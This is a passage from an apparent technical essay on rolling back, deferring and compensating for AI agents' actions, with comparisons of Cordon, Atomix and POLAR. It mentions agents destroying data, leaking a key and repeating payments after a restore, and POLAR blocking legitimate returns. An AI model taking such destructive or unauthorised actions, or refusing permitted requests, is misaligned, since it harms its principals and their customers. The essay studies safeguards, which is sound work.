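| Record out of the agent's reach | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | $65 |
| The same record, kept for longer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $22 |

Having any record saves about $220 per session here, and moving it out of the agent's reach saves nearly as much again. Keeping it for longer cuts the remaining loss by two-thirds. Faster recovery hardly matters. Halving *c* in the last row would save about $1 per session, because even there most of the expected loss comes from the 4% of cases in which recovery fails.

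Good undo may also make people less careful, for instance by encouraging them to turn off approval prompts. With the last arrangement, harmful sessions would have to become about 23 times as common before the company was worse off than with no record. But an average of $22 does not protect a company that could not survive a single loss of $500,000. Over ten thousand sessions, the last arrangement still leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one permanent loss.

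## Effects that leave the environment

Every undo mechanism described so far writes old data back to a place the principal controls. External effects, such as a sent email, a payment or a leaked password, reach places where nobody on the principal's side can do this. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, a rollback can restore every file on the computer, but the recipient will still have the list. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

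Some external effects are easier to repair than others. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless, but nobody can change a leaked medical history. According to *Revisable by Design*, improving the model or the prompt cannot make an action the agent has already taken easier to repair; only different tools or a later release can. That seems right for any single action, though a better model would presumably take fewer wrong ones.

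### Deferring what nobody can undo

Database researchers faced this problem long before it arose with AI agents. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as those of cash dispensers and airplane wings. By contrast, a database system can use a log to reverse changes to its data. Gray compared such a log to the string Theseus unrolled in the labyrinth. Theseus could undo his journey by following the string back, but he could not undo the killing of the Minotaur.

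Gray's rule is that a system must defer a real action until the transaction around it commits. When a customer asks for $100, the program only writes a note in the log to dispense it. The system discards the note if the transaction fails, and carries out each logged action if it commits. The actions have sequence numbers, so if the computer crashes partway through the list and restarts, it can skip the ones it has already carried out.

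The same difficulty appears in research on crash recovery as the "output commit problem", a name that Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, apply to AI agents. Suppose a program produces an output at step *t*, and *b* is the earliest step whose state it might still return to. The program may release the output only when

*b* ≥ *t*

In other words, it waits until no rollback can take it back to before the output.

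A cash machine meets this condition within moments, because the system never rolls back past a commit. But an agent's principal may discover a mistake a week later and want everything restored. Following the rule literally would then mean holding the agent's mail for a week. Someone therefore has to choose a point after which the principal can no longer roll back, and harm discovered later needs another remedy.

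### Sagas and compensation

The other remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets one that can't be undone. Gray traced it to bookkeeping, where accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another instead of erasing it. He also saw that deferral doesn't work for a travel agent, because airlines, hotels and car-rental firms each consider their own booking final. The travel agent can only cancel a finished booking, not abort it. Gray proposed recording, for each completed step, the name and details of its compensating transaction. Where no automatic compensation exists, the transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

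Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, gave the idea its standard form. Their worry was that long transactions tie up a database and delay shorter ones. They split a long transaction into a series of small ones, *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, and let other work run in between. Either the whole series finishes, or compensating transactions repair the part that ran. If the series breaks off after step *j*, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> compensates for *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, the full sequence is

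*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

Compensating for a step does not fully undo it, because other people can react before the compensation arrives. An agent might invite a colleague to a meeting in another city, then cancel it after the colleague has bought a non-refundable train ticket. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this "phantom compensation". The person who reacts may have no agreement with the agent's principal, so the only reliable measure is to control when the effect becomes visible to them.

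Compensation also requires knowing whether the original action took effect. If the connection drops just after an agent orders a payment, the agent may not know whether the bank paid. Requesting a refund could be wrong if the bank never paid, and trying again could pay twice if it did. In a conventional transaction system, the participants eventually run a recovery protocol to determine the outcome, but an outside service may not offer one.

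### A booking, a payment and an email

Suppose an agent arranges a trip for a client, and the last step is to rent a car. The amounts here are invented.

| Step | Treatment | If the trip falls through |
|---|---|---|
| Save the itinerary in the client's folder | Undo | The system restores the old file |
| Reserve a refundable flight | Compensate | The agent cancels, at no cost |
| Pay $400 for a hotel | Compensate | The agent cancels and loses a $50 fee |
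| Email the confirmation to the client's guests | Delay | The system deletes the unsent email |

If no car is available and the agent has carried out every step at once, the client loses $50 and the guests expect a trip that isn't happening. The agent could compensate for the email by sending an apology, but that wouldn't help a guest who had already booked time off work. If the system has held the email back, the client loses only the $50. If the agent had also checked for cars before paying for the hotel, the client would lose nothing, so it is better to put the steps most likely to fail before the ones that are expensive to reverse.

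In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe a system that handles a similar booking this way. It makes reservations immediately, holds the email until the whole transaction can commit, and cancels the reservations in reverse order if something fails. They tested it on 500 attempts to send an email that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or a step had timed out.

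| Arrangement | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email put in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every arrangement delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix and two other designs that held the email back all scored zero, so the delay itself probably explains the result more than anything particular to Atomix. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. The row with the wrong class is the most useful for anyone planning to deploy such a system, because the protection depends on a person having labelled each tool correctly in advance.

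Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a transaction ends with two bank transfers, the first may go through and the second fail. Only the banks could prevent that, by offering a way to prepare both transfers and then confirm them together.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes a deposit to cover losses that remain after compensation, such as a $50 fee. It excludes leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects because nobody can credibly estimate the damage beforehand. Actions with these effects need a hard block or explicit approval.

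### How Cordon holds actions back

Chen and colleagues, who made the projection argument about guards that receive too little information, built a system called Cordon to supply more of it. Cordon treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. In the outage example, where the agent's summary of the logs would leak an access key in a message to the engineers, Cordon works as follows:

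1. **Prepare.** Cordon intercepts each tool call. It applies file changes to a separate copy and puts the message in an outbox, with its recipient, its contents and the authority behind it. It also records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs.
2. **Validate.** When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting message and their origins together, against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. The record shows a path from a secret to an outside channel.
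3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the message. An action that needs approval stays in the outbox until a person decides.

After a crash, Cordon does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, it leaves a record for a person to resolve.

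Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Existing types of defence had stopped 14 of them, and Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a helper script added a line to the settings for remote logins. The request to run the script looked harmless, but the change was visible in Cordon's separate copy.

Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the stand-ins for the existing defences, which is a reason for some caution about the perfect score. Cordon can also stop an action by asking a person to approve it. In a timing test that granted every approval, the 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, so in practice some of the protection would depend on a reviewer who may be tired of prompts.

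Cordon did not seem to interfere with harmless work. On a sample of tasks from one public benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a sample from another, it completed every task both with and without Cordon.

To compare rollback methods, the researchers wrote five sequences in which an agent makes a bad change, and ran each three times. They then checked whether the agent could continue its task.

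| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left behind | Agent could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The simpler Git commands leave behind new files that Git was not tracking. The most thorough combination removes those files but failed in the sequence where the agent had changed a file's access permissions. Cordon does more bookkeeping before a failure, so its full cycle of failure, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for Git, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The comparison covers only local files, not what happens to a message after its release.

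Cordon's effect on running time is less clear. The risky workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds, including the approval wait, when every request was approved. When every request was refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the runs ended early, which doesn't happen in ordinary work. The best guide is probably the share of running time taken by Cordon's own processing, which was 22% to 23% excluding approval waits.

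Cordon covers only the actions that pass through it. For plugins it can't inspect and services that change without notice, it keeps records for an audit but doesn't guarantee that anything can be reversed. Its shell commands have no network access by default, which would probably have stopped the single call that deleted PocketOS's volume. But if Crane had allowed connections to Railway to let the agent manage his servers, the outcome would have depended on whether his policy had a rule about deleting volumes.

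### Undo agents, recorded compensations and POLAR

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) adapt the database transaction to AI agents. They define an agentic transaction as a limited run of model and tool calls that commits only if it meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the system rolls back the run's effects or compensates for them. Their agent repeatedly explores data, runs code and validates the result, and it keeps failed attempts out of the files and memory that later steps use.

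On 104 data-science tasks, this agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to about three points. The tasks consist of analysing data files, so the result is evidence that discarding failed attempts leads to better answers, but not evidence about payments or emails. The validation also has a different purpose from Cordon's. It checks whether the data support the agent's work, which would not stop the agent from sending an accurate report to the wrong person.

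*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two other systems that concentrate on repair. STRATUS, which fixes faults in cloud services, has an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to reverse them. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that a model can invent a compensation that doesn't work, so it takes its compensations from a log of what the agent did.

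Designers disagree about whether an agent needs fresh permission to compensate for an earlier action. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that allows an action also allows its compensation, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization. The stricter rule seems safer when the compensation moves money or deletes something, because a mistaken refund is itself an authorized action that causes harm. But it is slower, which matters if the compensation has to arrive before anyone reacts. These questions have received little attention so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

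POLAR itself tries to predict, before an action runs, whether anybody could reverse it. A person writes down in advance how each tool can be reversed and how reliable that route is. For a proposed action, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps *π* that would undo it. Each step *u* gets a score *φ*(*u*) between 0 and 1, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min<sub>*u* ∈ *π*</sub> *φ*(*u*)

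POLAR scores a compensation that loses something as *w* × (1 − *ℓ*), where *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *ℓ* is a weight for the loss. If *w* is 0.95 and *ℓ* is 0.10, cancelling a hotel booking scores 0.855. POLAR blocks actions that score below 0.80, so it would allow the booking. Sending an email scores 0, so POLAR would always block the confirmation email.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but one stronger model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. The calls that POLAR blocked most often in the shop included returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

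POLAR's gains may not come from predicting reversibility. When the researchers removed nearly all of the reversal entries for the airline, so that POLAR refused almost every change, the task score of the one model they tested still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with all the entries in place. The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR's reversibility scores might be more useful for deciding which actions to hold back or ask about than for deciding which to refuse.

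### When a restored agent repeats an action

Rollback can itself cause external effects. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the first transfer and sends the money again, so Bob ends up with $1,000.

Banks and other services guard against this much as Gray suggested, by ignoring a request whose reference number they have already processed. An ordinary program sends the same reference when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may generate a different reference, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't fully solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

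The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. The trials used a single model and simulated services, with the checkpoint just before the irreversible step, so they show that the fault can happen but not how common it is. The fault does occur in practice. Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails and charges.

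Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. If a manager's approval is a single-use token and the harness returns the agent to a moment before it used the token, the agent has the token again. A server that checks only whether the token is genuine will accept it a second time, but in the tests, a server that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every such attempt.

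Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the state that the harness restores. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the system would return the old reply to the agent instead of running the call again. If the recipient or the amount differs, the system would block the call until somebody confirms that it is a new action. They have not built or tested this, and the second model could misjudge a call. A simpler, partial fix would be for the harness to generate the payment reference and keep it outside the checkpoint.

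Restoring an agent is also often not enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs from public collections and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. None of the runs involved harm to outside systems, which is a limit of the public collections.

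### What it costs to hold actions back

Some actions lose their value if they wait. The engineers in the outage example need the message while the service is down, and Cordon holds it until the task is ready to commit. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that a check during the delay catches it, *L* the loss it would cause, *v* the cost of each minute of waiting and *t* the number of minutes. Holding the action back is worthwhile when

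*p* × *d* × *L* > *v* × *t*

Suppose one outage message in a thousand would leak something, each leak would cost $20,000, and a check catches 80% of leaks. Checking a message then saves $16 on average. If the outage costs $100 a minute and the check delays the message by ten minutes, the delay costs $1,000, so the system should release the message at once. For a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, with a one-in-200 chance of a mistake, the same check saves $200 on average, and waiting an hour may cost almost nothing.

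These figures are invented, but they suggest that a single holding time for all actions would be a poor design. Shorter transactions reduce the wait. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend one transaction for each phase of the work, which is larger than a single call but smaller than a whole long task. However, a check at the end of a phase can take less of the later work into account. For the outage message, a fast check for secrets before release would probably be better than either extreme.

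A more basic objection is that delaying an action prevents harm only if something recognises the action as harmful before its release. The outbox only gives that check more time and evidence. The threshold Cordon used to catch a mass deletion would not stop the deletion of one irreplaceable file, and holding `terraform destroy` for Grigorev's approval would have sent it to someone who had already agreed to it.

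The objection is correct, but it applies to every safeguard that relies on judgment. Even when the policy is no better than before, holding actions back still helps in two situations. The agent or its principal may notice a mistake before the action is released, as people often do moments after sending an email. A later step may also fail and make an earlier message wrong, as in the trip without a car, and then holding the message back helps without anyone having to recognise harm.

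Holding back an action also delays any reply the agent needs. When Atomix holds an email, it returns a notice that the email is in the queue. That is enough for a confirmation that needs no response, but not for a question to a hotel about whether a room has step-free access. Negotiations are harder still, because each message depends on the answer to the last one. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by making reservations immediately, so that the agent gets real confirmation numbers, and cancelling them if necessary.

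When an agent needs a reply to a message it can't take back, it has to send the message, and the principal can no longer roll back to a point before it was sent. A company can still limit what the message may contain. For example, a question about a room doesn't need to include the client's passport number. For work that is mostly conversation, such as sales or customer support, an outbox will protect very little unless a check runs on every message.

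### Larger authority and many copies

The tests of Cordon, Atomix and POLAR involved files, messages and simulated bookings, so any conclusion about power grids or weapons is an extrapolation. But the reasoning applies fairly directly to those cases, and most of the problems get worse with scale.

Compensation assumes that someone can make up for the loss. In finance this often works for a single mistaken payment, because the bank, the customer and the money all still exist. It works less well when an agent sells a large holding by mistake, because other traders react to the falling price and buying the shares back doesn't reverse their trades. This is phantom compensation involving thousands of people. An infrastructure operator can restore a hospital's power within minutes, but a patient may already have died.

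Weapons are the extreme case. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay uses a fired missile as an example of a real action, joking that the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". That would correct the stock records, as a saga requires, but the target would still be destroyed.

When an effect cannot be undone, the chance of recovery *r* in the previous section's formula is zero, and the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Safety then depends on making the harmful action less likely or limiting how much it can destroy. Many dangerous actions can still be delayed, such as opening a dam or moving a pension fund's money, where an hour's wait does little harm compared with the possible loss. Delay is least available where a decision has to be made within seconds, as in missile defence, which is a reason to be especially reluctant to give an agent authority over such decisions.

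Many copies of the same agent can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents make one each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake in the same situation, there may be no harm for years and then 10,000 harmful actions in one day. The average is the same in both cases, but a team that can correct 50 mistakes a day would easily keep up in the first case and need 200 days to catch up in the second.

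Real agents fall somewhere in between, but in the ROGUE-AI tests mistakes depended mostly on the situation. A change that reaches every agent, such as a new version of a shared tool, could therefore cause many mistakes at once. Compensation also gets harder, because undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that have already built on it.

Holding actions back can limit the damage even if no check recognises the harm in advance. If a company lets 100 of its 10,000 agents act first and makes the rest wait for the results, a mistake that all of them would make does about 1% of the damage, as long as somebody notices it before the rest act. Software companies already release updates this way. The method works for actions that a company repeats many times, but it doesn't help with a single irreversible action by an agent with enough authority to do serious damage, because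 there are no earlier results to learn from.
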